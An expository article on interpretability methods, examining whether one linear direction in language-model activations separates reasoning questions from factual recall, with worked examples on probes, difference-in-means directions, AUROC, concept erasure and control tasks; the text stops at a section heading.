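# Whether a single linear direction separates reasoning tasks from factual recall in language models

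## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Researchers often sort the questions they give language models into reasoning tasks, which need several steps of inference or calculation, and factual recall, which needs a stored fact. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each: "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?" and "What is the capital city of the USA?" A model processes both questions with the same parameters, computing many thousands of intermediate numbers along the way. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report that a single weighted sum of those numbers is enough to tell the two kinds of question apart, because it is high for reasoning questions and low for recall questions. The weights in the sum define a direction in the space of the model's internal states, hence the claim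 that a single direction separates reasoning from recall.

The claim is exciting if, as Hong and colleagues hypothesise, a model has a "memorization mode" and a mode in which it applies general rules, and this direction moves it between them. But the direction might only reflect differences in the text, which would make the claim close to trivial. Maths problems contain digits and trivia questions contain names, so almost any numerical summary of the text would differ between them. Judging how far the evidence supports Hong and colleagues' hypothesis requires a few definitions.

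### From a question to a single number

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Every layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. For token $x_i$ at layer $l$ the update is

$$h^{(l)}(x_i) = h^{(l-1)}(x_i) + a^{(l)}(x_i) + m^{(l)}(x_i)$$

Here $a$ is the output of the attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m$ is the output of the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. The running total is the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token position is called an activation, or hidden state. In a toy model with three numbers per activation, if a vector arrives at a layer as (3, 1, 2), attention adds (0, 2, 1) and the MLP adds (1, 1, −1), then it leaves as (4, 4, 2). Real activations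 are much longer. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) studied Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model whose activations have 1,024 numbers at each of its 28 layers.

A prompt of 30 tokens yields 30 activations per layer, so researchers have to choose which to analyze. Hong and colleagues and Nabi both use the activation at the last token of the prompt. In these models, each position can draw only on its own token and those before it, so only the last position's activation can reflect the whole prompt. The model also computes the first token of its answer there. Depending on the prompt format, the last token may be a formatting marker rather than a word of the question.

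A direction is a vector of length one. The simplest way to find one is difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on recall questions from the average activation on reasoning questions and scales the result to length one. If the averages in the toy model are (4, 5, 1) for reasoning and (1, 1, 1) for recall, the difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0).

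The projection of an activation onto a direction is their dot product: multiply matching entries and add. If the arithmetic question has the activation (4, 4, 2), its projection is 0.6×4 + 0.8×4 + 0×2 = 5.6. If the capital question has the activation (1, 2, 3), its projection is 2.2. The two class averages project to 6.4 and 1.4, and a threshold halfway between them, at 3.9, puts both questions on the correct side. That is all it means for one number to tell them apart. (Nabi subtracts the average training activation first. In the toy case this turns the two scores into 1.7 and −1.7 and moves the threshold to 0, and nothing else changes.)

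A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, but an optimiser chooses the weights. The usual kind, logistic regression, learns a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$, computes $z = w \cdot h + b$, and converts $z$ to a probability with $1/(1+e^{-z})$. With $w$ = (1, 1, −1) and $b$ = −4, the arithmetic question gets $z$ = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88 that it is a reasoning task. The capital question gets $z$ = −4, which gives a probability of 0.02. Scaled to unit length, $w$ becomes the probe-weight direction, roughly (0.58, 0.58, −0.58). Its cosine with the difference-in-means direction is 0.81, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. The two methods therefore give noticeably different directions, and both separate the two questions.

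A probe with 1,024 weights can fit almost any labels when there are few questions. If ten questions are labelled by coin toss, the probe will typically reproduce all ten labels but do no better than chance on an eleventh. Probes should therefore be judged only on held-out questions, which are not used in fitting. With 400 questions, a researcher might fit the probe on 320, test it on the other 80, and rotate until every question has been in the test group. Difference in means also needs to be tested on held-out questions, because its averages and threshold come from labelled data.

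The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random reasoning question scores above a random recall question. Unlike accuracy, it does not depend on where the threshold is set. Suppose three held-out reasoning questions score 5.6, 4.8 and 2.0, and three recall questions score 2.2, 1.5 and 0.9. The reasoning question scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 1.0 means that every reasoning question scores above every recall question, however small the gap.

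### The linear representation hypothesis

A transformer's layers contain many nonlinear functions, so it isn't obvious that a weighted sum should be able to detect a concept. The expectation that it should is called the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, state it informally as the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in some representation space. They observe that people have meant at least three things by it.

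In the subspace sense, a concept is a difference vector. Park and colleagues define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as king and queen or man and woman. Each word $y$ has an output vector $\gamma(y)$. The model scores $y$ as the next word by comparing $\gamma(y)$ with its final activation $\lambda$. The concept has a linear representation if there is one vector $\bar\gamma$ such that every pair's difference, for example $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$, is a positive multiple of $\bar\gamma$.

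In the measurement sense, a concept is something a linear probe can read. Park and colleagues prove that once the next word is known to be either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" equal $\alpha\,\lambda^\top\bar\gamma$ for some positive number $\alpha$. The difference vector $\bar\gamma$ therefore already works as a probe.

The intervention sense concerns steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the activations while the model runs. In this sense, a concept is something that steering can change without affecting other concepts. For example, adding the right vector to $\lambda$ raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king". In one test with the prompt "Long live the", a modest addition made "queen" the most likely next word.

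The vector used to measure a concept generally differs from the vector used to steer it. Park and colleagues reconcile the two by replacing the ordinary dot product with a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. They tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, including verb tense, plural, gender and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, the differences between the vectors of paired words lined up much better than those between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts.

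This is good evidence about words at the output end of a model, but later papers sometimes conclude more from it than it supports. Park and colleagues say they do not address the activations of intermediate layers, which provide much of the evidence in studies of reasoning and recall. Nabi misreads the formalisation, citing it as a statement about the residual stream in general rather than about any specific layer.

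In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. Changing the units is the easiest way to see how far the senses differ. Suppose someone rewrites the toy model so that the first entry of every activation doubles and the next layer compensates, leaving the model's answers unchanged. The difference vector (3, 4, 0) becomes (6, 4, 0), but the probe weights (1, 1, −1) must become (0.5, 1, −1) for the probe to give the same scores. The two vectors are different kinds of object because they respond in opposite ways to the change of units, even though a computer may store both as three numbers. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes a similar distinction between features that a model represents linearly and features that are linearly accessible. The model's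 vectors for "cat" and "happy" may overlap, but a probe for "cat" can still ignore "happy" if its weights are at right angles to the "happy" vector.

Steering the capital question's activation by adding twice the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) necessarily raises its projection from 2.2 to 4.2, past the threshold of 3.9. Only an experiment can show whether this also changes the model's answer.

The transformer's architecture also gives a reason to expect linear structure. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) note that parts of a transformer communicate through linear maps, including the final step from activation to next-word scores. They prove that a feature which such a map can recover must lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. To test the idea, they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and used an MLP, a nonlinear reader, to produce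 the answer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations managed about 20%. In the runs where a regular circular structure emerged, the linear probe succeeded too. The experiment suggests that linear readers encourage linear structure. But the theorem assumes that a linear map can recover the feature, so it gives no reason to think that one can recover task type. The subspace may also have more than one dimension.

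### Features that need two or more dimensions

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which models represent all features as linear directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some features that way. The strong version has well-documented counterexamples.

The best-known examples of features that need more than one dimension come from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week, and also the months of the year, in order around a circle, which needs two dimensions. If Monday is at angle 0 on a circle of radius 1, Tuesday and Sunday both project to 0.62 on the axis through Monday. No other single axis preserves the cyclic order either.

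Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible only if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude together form a reducible feature, because they are two one-dimensional features side by side. The researchers also checked whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. When the researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything else to its average, the effect in early layers was almost as large as that of swapping the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of 49 and 10 of 144 right, so a model can evidently contain such a structure without being able to use it to solve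 these problems.

Engels and colleagues count the circles as linear in the sense that they lie in a flat two-dimensional subspace, but reject the restriction to one dimension. They report finding few interpretable examples and say they don't know how common such features are. As further exceptions, Lee and colleagues list spirals for numbers in two-digit addition and relations for which GPT-J and OLMo 7B show no linear representation, such as the one from a company to its chief executive, which rarely appear together in training text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, while accepting that directions approximate some features well. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) similarly models activations as sums of points on many nearly perpendicular shapes, only some of which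 are straight rays.

The weak version has the opposite problem, because no counterexample can refute it. Lee and colleagues propose that a claim of linear representation should name a model, a place in the model, a feature and a dataset. An experiment on a model trained to play the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The activations contained the board state all along, but the experimenters had first described it by color instead of by player.

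### Why task type is an odd candidate

Gender in a pair like "king" and "queen" fits Park and colleagues' definition because one can change it without changing anything else and read its value off the output word. Task type has neither property. No edit turns "(5+2)*3" into a question about a capital city while preserving the rest of its content. The closest equivalent would be a pair such as "What is the atomic number of oxygen?" and "What is twice the atomic number of oxygen?", but most datasets in this literature are not made of such pairs. Nor can one read the task type off answers such as "21" and "Washington". It is a property of the whole prompt, and somebody has to assign it.

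Researchers do not agree on what distinguishes reasoning from recall. The simplest definition uses the task label, which counts a question as reasoning if it comes from a maths collection and as recall if it comes from a trivia collection. Nabi uses GSM8K (school maths word problems) and MATH-500 for reasoning, and PopQA and TriviaQA for recall. Nabi treats "factual recall" as an operational category and does not equate it with memorisation, because a model may answer a factual question by retrieval, from general knowledge or by reasoning.

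A more ambitious definition counts steps of inference. Hong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to score questions from MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark, from 0 for pure recall to 1 for strictly multi-step reasoning, and classed those above 0.5 as reasoning. Their scoring guidelines add 0.5 if the question contains numerical values, 0.3 for each required calculation and 0.2 for unit conversions, and subtract 0.4 if the answer appears verbatim in science textbooks. A worked example in the prompt, about an apartment owner's legal liability, scores 0.35 and is classed as memory, even though the prompt describes it as requiring multi-step reasoning. This definition of reasoning therefore gives heavy weight to calculation.

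When Hong and colleagues define memorisation explicitly, they use a third idea, robustness. In their definition, a model has memorised a problem if it solves the familiar version but fails on systematic variations. GSM-Symbolic provides such variations by taking 100 question templates from GSM8K and generating 50 versions of each, with different numbers and other details, for a total of 5,000 questions. Robustness depends on both the model and the question, so a label attached to the question in advance cannot capture the fact that one model can reason through a question that another answers from memory.

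Research on privacy and copyright uses a narrower notion, verbatim memorisation, in which a model reproduces passages of its training text word for word. A related notion, counterfactual memorisation, measures how much a model's predictions would change if it had been trained without one of its examples. Hong and colleagues leave open whether this and their own robustness notion share a mechanism.

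These definitions can classify the same question differently. A GSM8K problem counts as reasoning by its task label and almost certainly by GPT-4o's score, but a model may answer it from memory if it leaked into the training data, a possibility that Hong and colleagues raise. Naming the capital of the USA is the standard example of recall, but the fact appears in so many places in the training text that deleting any one of them would make no difference, so it would hardly count as memorised in the counterfactual sense. A direction that separates reasoning from recall under one definition therefore may not separate them under the others.

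### Five separate claims

"A single direction separates reasoning from recall" can mean several things, and the studies often switch between meanings. The title of Hong and colleagues' paper uses the phrase "mediated by a single direction", which asserts both that one direction is enough and that the model's behaviour depends on it. These two claims need different evidence.

1. The classes are linearly decodable. Some linear probe predicts the label of held-out questions well, for a given model, layer and dataset. Good held-out accuracy or AUROC establishes this, and it is compatible with a probe that reads digits or vocabulary.

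2. One direction suffices. A threshold on a single projection does as well as a probe that is free to choose weights for every entry of the activation. The comparison is only informative if the full probe had room to do better.

3. Only one direction exists. This is much stronger than saying that one suffices. If reasoning questions in the toy model always have large first and second entries and recall questions always have small ones, then (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both reach an AUROC of 1.0, and they are at right angles to each other. Nabi makes the same point about real activations: near-perfect classification does not pick out a unique direction. To support uniqueness, a researcher has to remove the direction and show that no new probe can recover the label.

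4. The model uses it. Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation from its use, and a probe bears only on formation. Evidence of use comes from interventions, in which researchers change the activation along the direction and look for the corresponding change in the model's answers. They also need to rule out that any disturbance of similar size would have done the same.

5. It stays the same after further training. Reinforcement learning, for example, changes a model's weights and may turn the direction. A new probe fitted after training can reach an AUROC of 1.0 even if its weights point somewhere quite different from the old ones, so the evidence has to come from comparing the old and new directions or from testing the old direction on the new activations.

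## What it shows when one dimension matches a full linear probe

Nabi finds that a single projection sorts 400 reasoning and recall questions as well as a full 1,024-dimensional linear probe does. A projection onto a linear probe's weight vector will always match the probe. This holds even if length, topic and format each have their own direction, because a weighted sum of those directions is itself a single direction. Nabi takes the match as evidence that the model does not spread the distinction over several directions, on the assumption that a probe combining several directions would beat any single projection. Since it can't, the match doesn't support that conclusion.

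### A linear probe already outputs one number

With two classes, a logistic-regression probe computes $z = w\cdot h + b$, and nothing else about the activation affects its answer. The probe-weight direction is $\hat w = w/\lVert w\rVert$, so

$$z = \lVert w\rVert\,(\hat w\cdot h) + b$$

Because the length $\lVert w\rVert$ is positive and $b$ is the same for every question, sorting questions by $z$ gives the same order as sorting them by the projection $\hat w\cdot h$. AUROC depends only on that order, so it is the same for both. In the toy model, $w$ = (1, 1, −1) has length 1.73. The arithmetic question projects to 3.46 and the capital question to 0, and applying the formula gives the probe's scores of 2 and −4.

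The two AUROCs are equal for any model, dataset and label, including labels assigned by coin toss. So when a study reports that the probe-weight direction matches the full probe it came from, at the same layer and on the same test questions, it is reporting an identity. (A probe for more than two classes computes one score per class, and with $k$ classes it can use up to $k-1$ dimensions.)

In practice, the identity can fail if the probe's weights and the activations are in different units. Many researchers rescale each entry of the activation to a standard deviation of 1 before they fit a probe. The weights then apply to the rescaled entries, so to project raw activations, one has to divide each weight by its entry's original standard deviation, as *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) does. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out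 that this division enlarges the weights on entries that barely vary, so the resulting direction can be one along which activations vary little. In one of Jiang's models, activations varied no more along the probe direction than along a random one.

### Difference in means against the best direction

Comparing the probe with the difference-in-means direction is more informative. That direction depends only on the class averages, not on how widely questions scatter around them, so it can do worse than the probe.

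Suppose that the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and that both classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each entry varies within a class and how the entries vary together. Let $\delta$ be the mean reasoning activation minus the mean recall activation. Now project one random reasoning question and one random recall question onto $w$. The gap between their scores has mean $w\cdot\delta$ and variance $2\,w^\top\Sigma w$, so the chance that the reasoning question scores higher is

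$$\text{AUROC}(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top\Sigma w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The direction that maximises this is $w_\star = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, the inverse covariance times the mean difference. *HalluTracer* (2026) gives a short proof. Since $\delta = \Sigma w_\star$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

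$$(w\cdot\delta)^2 = (w^\top\Sigma w_\star)^2 \le (w^\top\Sigma w)(w_\star^\top\Sigma w_\star)$$

Dividing by $w^\top\Sigma w$ shows that $w_\star$ maximizes the ratio of squared mean gap to within-class variance. This result is old, and *Maximum smoothed likelihood method for the combination of multiple diagnostic tests* (2026) credits Su and Liu with establishing the best linear combination of biomarkers in 1993. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that logistic regression finds the same direction given unlimited data of this kind.

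Now take two features that vary independently within each class. One might track the digits in a prompt and the other its length. Reasoning questions average +1 on both and recall questions average −1 on both, so $\delta$ = (2, 2). The formula gives these AUROCs when both features have a standard deviation of 1, and when the second feature's standard deviation is 5:

| Direction | Standard deviations 1 and 1 | Standard deviations 1 and 5 |
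|---|---|---|
| First feature alone | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Second feature alone | 0.921 | 0.611 |
| Difference in means, (1, 1) | 0.977 | 0.710 |
| Best linear direction | 0.977, along (1, 1) | 0.925, along (25, 1) |

When the two features have equal spreads, difference in means matches the best possible probe exactly. By Nabi's argument, one direction should then carry the signal, but there are two separate features at right angles, and each works well alone. When the spreads are unequal, difference in means performs much worse than the best probe because it gives the noisy second feature as much weight as the clean first one. The same argument would now imply several directions, although the first feature alone nearly matches the best probe. The comparison is misleading in both cases because it measures the direction of the mean difference relative to the scatter within each class, not how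 many features separate the classes.

The direction that best predicts a label also may not be the direction along which the classes differ. Sadeghi and Becker point out that multiplying the best direction by the covariance recovers the mean difference. In the second example, (25, 1) becomes (25, 25), which points along (1, 1). In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that represents truth and preferred difference in means, because logistic regression can miss such a direction when the statements also vary in some unrelated way. They report that difference in means classifies about as accurately as logistic regression and finds directions with more influence on the model's outputs.

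In other cases the loss of accuracy is large. Sadeghi and Becker tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B on two labels: whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. They had fewer examples than dimensions, so their estimate of $\Sigma$ had no inverse, and they used

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$$

A very large $\lambda$ produces the difference in means, and a smaller one corrects more for the covariance. The best directions reached held-out AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering, however, worked better with a large $\lambda$. For truthfulness, a direction close to the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference in means did, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text.

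Difference in means therefore does not always match the full probe, so Nabi's result gives some information about geometry, but it gives less when both scores are close to 1.0. If both features in the example had a standard deviation of 0.25, either one alone would give an AUROC of 1.0000 to four decimal places, and so would their sum. AUROC would then not show any gain from combining them.

### Removing one direction is always enough

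Removing the difference-in-means direction gives both classes the same mean activation, which guarantees that a new linear probe will fail. That failure is therefore not further evidence that one direction carries all the information about the label. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that if every class has the same mean activation, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess under any convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss at an average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses, as is true of squared error and the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression.

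The proof takes three lines. Let $y$ be the label, $L$ the loss and $\mu$ the mean that the classes share. For any linear predictor,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[L(w\cdot h+b,\,y)] &= \sum_y P(y)\,\mathbb{E}[L(w\cdot h+b,\,y)\mid y]\\
&\ge \sum_y P(y)\,L(w\cdot\mathbb{E}[h\mid y]+b,\,y)\\
&= \sum_y P(y)\,L(w\cdot\mu+b,\,y)
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line applies Jensen's inequality, replacing each class's predictions with their average. The third uses the assumption that the means are equal. The result is the loss from predicting $w\cdot\mu+b$ for every question, which is at least as large as the loss from the best constant prediction.

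Conversely, if $\delta$ is not zero, some linear predictor beats the best constant guess. Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of the questions are reasoning questions, so the best constant guess gives every question the probability $\pi$. If logistic regression starts from this guess, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is $-\pi(1-\pi)\,\delta$, so a small step along $\delta$ lowers the loss.

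A single projection equalises the means of two classes. If $\hat d$ is the unit vector along the difference in means $\delta$, replacing each activation $h$ with $h - (h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$ changes that difference to $\delta - (\delta\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d = 0$. In both worked examples, removing the direction (1, 1) leaves only the first feature minus the second, which averages 0 in both classes and has an AUROC of 0.5.

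If new probes fail after a researcher removes the difference-in-means direction, their failure is therefore not evidence that only one direction exists. Probes fitted to the same data have to fail, however many features carried the label. In the first example, they fail even though each feature alone reached 0.921.

The method that Belrose and colleagues propose, also called LEACE, equalises the means while changing the activations as little as possible. For two classes, their formula reduces to

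$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top\Sigma_h^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma_h^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance and $\mu$ the mean of all activations together. The fraction measures the label along the best probe direction, and the correction then runs along the mean difference. Take a recall question in the second example whose noisy feature happens to be high, at (−1, 9). Plain mean projection moves it to (−5, 5), a distance of 5.7. LEACE moves it to about (−0.4, 9.6), a distance of 0.9.

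### Why some methods remove dozens of directions

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) seems to contradict the theorem. Its method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier, removes its weight direction from the data, trains another classifier on what is left, and repeats until classifiers do no better than chance. They applied it to gender in GloVe word vectors, using 7,500 male-associated, 7,500 female-associated and 7,500 neutral words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated from female-associated words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. They concluded that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

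In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with mean projection. In the two-class version, one projection lowered accuracy to 50.6%, while iterative nullspace projection needed 14 rounds to reach 50.51%. The iterative method needed more rounds because each one removed the direction of a classifier's weights instead of the difference between the class means.

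In the worked example with unequal spreads, removing the best probe direction, (25, 1), leaves a gap between the class means, and a new probe still reaches an AUROC of 0.61. Haghighatkhah and colleagues explain a further problem with the support vector machines that Ravfogel and colleagues used. These classifiers maximize the gap between the classes, so only the points near the boundary determine the direction. Removing that direction can leave most points in the two classes well separated.

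Jiang gives the simplest case. Suppose an activation contains the label twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses only the first entry. Removing that entry makes that probe fail, but a new probe can still recover the label perfectly from the second. Mean projection removes the direction $(1, 1)$, which erases both copies.

Jiang found the same pattern in small sequence models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. After Jiang removed the first probe's direction, new probes stayed within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. In most settings, probes still performed above chance even after the iterative method had removed its limit of 100 directions from layers only 128 dimensions wide.

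This matters for studies that delete a probe's direction to see whether a model needs it. On two of Jiang's three tasks, deleting one direction lowered the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%, but it left the label in place, so the small drop doesn't show whether the models used the label. Deleting the larger subspace removed 78 to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten settings, while deleting random subspaces of the same size removed less than 4%.

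Removing many directions also damages more unrelated information. Haghighatkhah and colleagues checked the three nearest neighbours of each of 40 random words. Mean projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours, and iterative nullspace projection changed 43. Belrose and colleagues compared methods for erasing 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, an older language model. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of the iterative method removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

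Neither count measures how many dimensions a label occupies, because mean projection always needs one dimension for two classes, and the number of rounds in the iterative method depends heavily on the classifier.

### What can survive when the means are equal

The theorem concerns convex losses, and neither accuracy nor AUROC is one. Suppose that nine reasoning questions score 1 on some feature, a tenth scores −9, and ten recall questions all score 0. The outlier brings the reasoning average down to 0, the same as the recall average, so logistic regression gives the feature no weight. Yet the feature has an AUROC of 0.9, and a threshold at 0.5 classifies 19 of the 20 questions correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues suggest replacing the mean with the Tukey median, a kind of centre point that outliers cannot move far, but it takes a lot of computation in high dimensions.

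Nonlinear probes can also recover information that linear probes cannot. On the GloVe vectors, a small neural network still identified gender with 81.6% accuracy after one mean projection, and with 85.0% after 35 rounds of the iterative method.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two more cases. The guarantee covers only the data used to compute the means, and the means will differ slightly on new questions. A label can also stay readable within subgroups after it has become unreadable overall. He, Li and colleagues erased information about chest tubes from chest X-ray representations, but could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis. Likewise, after task type is erased, a probe that fails on the full set of questions might still separate reasoning from recall among questions that contain digits.

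### More dimensions than questions

A linear probe can fit any labelling of up to $d+1$ points in $d$ dimensions, as long as the points are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line. Each question gives one equation, $w\cdot h_i + b = y_i$, and the probe has $d+1$ unknowns. Qwen3-0.6B has 1,024 dimensions, so a probe can fit any labelling of up to 1,025 questions. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem implies that even with 2,050 questions, a probe can separate half of all labellings.

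Perfect accuracy on a few hundred training questions is therefore what one should expect, whatever the labels mean. (Equalising the class means does prevent a perfect fit to those same questions, but only because it forces a coincidence among the points, so that they are no longer in general position.)

Having few questions also makes the probe's direction less trustworthy, because many directions separate the training data perfectly and the fitting method determines which one is chosen. As the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, logistic regression tends towards the direction with the widest gap between the classes, according to Sadeghi and Becker, so questions near the boundary again have most of the influence. Letting $\lambda$ shrink to zero in their formula instead gives the part of the mean difference that lies outside all the within-class variation in the training data.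 Every training question in a class then gets exactly the same score, which looks like perfect separation but will not carry over to new questions.

Difference-in-means directions are more stable than probe weights. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* reports how well directions computed from two halves of a dataset agree. In one model, the agreement for English text was 0.858 for difference in means and 0.516 for probe weights. For Yoruba it was 0.105 and −0.016, so neither method found a reproducible direction.

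One dimension may match the full probe simply because the probe is poorly estimated. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), difference in means and the full probe scored almost the same on most styles of medical text, but difference in means was better by an average of 0.070 AUROC on one style. With unlimited data from the test distribution, the best linear direction would score at least as well as difference in means. Because a fitted probe can score worse, it is not a reliable upper limit.

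### Held-out questions, control tasks and the choice of layer

Held-out testing catches a probe that has memorised its training questions, provided that closely related questions stay in the same fold. If a dataset has 50 versions of one maths problem, all of them belong in the same fold. But it doesn't detect confounds. If maths questions contain digits in both the training and test folds, a probe that only detects digits can still score well on the test fold.

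A common extra check is to fit the probe to shuffled labels. It should then score about 0.5 on held-out questions, and Nabi's scores 0.48. A clearly higher score would suggest that test questions have leaked into training. The check cannot show whether a probe has too much capacity, because random labels contain no pattern that any probe, however flexible, could apply to held-out questions.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a more demanding test, applied to probes that identify parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets one random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed on new sentences by memorising each word's tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%.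 The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's high score on real parts of speech is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents them.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks look nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, and the best strategy is pure memorisation. The objection has some force for grammar, but for task type the main worry is that a probe detects vocabulary or topic. A comparable control would give each topic, such as algebra, geometry, films or capital cities, a random label shared by all its questions. If a probe can predict those labels on held-out questions, it can detect topics, and topic alone could explain its success at separating reasoning from recall.

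Another control is to shuffle the real labels only among examples that share a suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict success or failure from hidden states at different positions. Success rates vary with position, so a probe could score well from position alone. Shuffling within each position preserves those rates but breaks every other link between hidden states and labels. The real probes beat the control probes by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A study of reasoning and recall could similarly shuffle labels among prompts of the same length.

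A simpler remedy is to use the score of a classifier trained only on surface features as the baseline, instead of 0.5. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), the best direction scored 0.97, and such a classifier came within 17 points of it. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) leaves no gap, tracing a perfect probe score entirely to differences in format.

The choice of layer can also inflate results. On a test set of 40 reasoning and 40 recall questions, the AUROC of a score with no predictive value will typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.065. If a researcher tries 28 layers with independent errors and reports the best, the result will average about 0.63. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) discloses that it reports the maximum over layers without a further holdout. Choosing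 the layer on the training folds alone avoids the problem.

When many layers reach a perfect score, inflation matters less, but the choice of "best layer" becomes arbitrary. In some of Jiang's models, probes were perfect at two to four consecutive layers. The layer selected differed between training runs of one model, and deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by 12 to 14% at one layer but had no effect at the other. Jiang therefore takes the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the maximum.

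### Tests that could reveal a second dimension

Two class means always lie on a line, so comparing them can never reveal more than one dimension, but comparing three or more can. Suppose that algebra questions average (4, 0) on two features, logic puzzles average (0, 4) and recall questions average (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 on each feature. A researcher who pools algebra and logic as "reasoning" gets the direction (1, 1), which separates reasoning from recall with an AUROC of 0.977. No linear probe does better. But comparing each task with recall separately gives the direction (1, 0) for algebra and (0, 1) for logic. The algebra direction separates algebra from recall with an AUROC of 0.998, but it separates logic puzzles from recall no better than chance.

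Finer labels would reveal this structure. If the distinction reflected a single scale of "amount of reasoning", the means for algebra, logic, one-step arithmetic and recall would fall roughly along a line, and a second dimension would not help a probe tell the four apart on held-out questions. A researcher could create such labels by using Hong and colleagues' scores from 0 to 1 to sort the questions into several bands instead of two.

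Fitting a separate direction for each subtype and comparing the directions is more direct, but it needs a baseline, because two estimates of the same direction never agree perfectly. If directions fitted on two halves of the algebra questions have a cosine of only 0.52, then a cosine of 0.5 between the algebra and logic directions is not evidence that those directions differ.

Transfer between datasets avoids this difficulty because it tests the direction on new questions. A researcher might fit a direction on GSM8K and PopQA, then apply it unchanged to logic puzzles and a different trivia collection. If it failed to separate them, that would suggest the direction was specific to the original datasets. Success would be weaker evidence if both pairs of datasets shared a confound. For example, a direction that tracks digits will transfer from one maths collection to another. A stronger test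 would pair reasoning questions without digits, such as logic puzzles in words, with recall questions that contain many, such as questions about dates.

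## The 2025 study that proposed a reasoning direction

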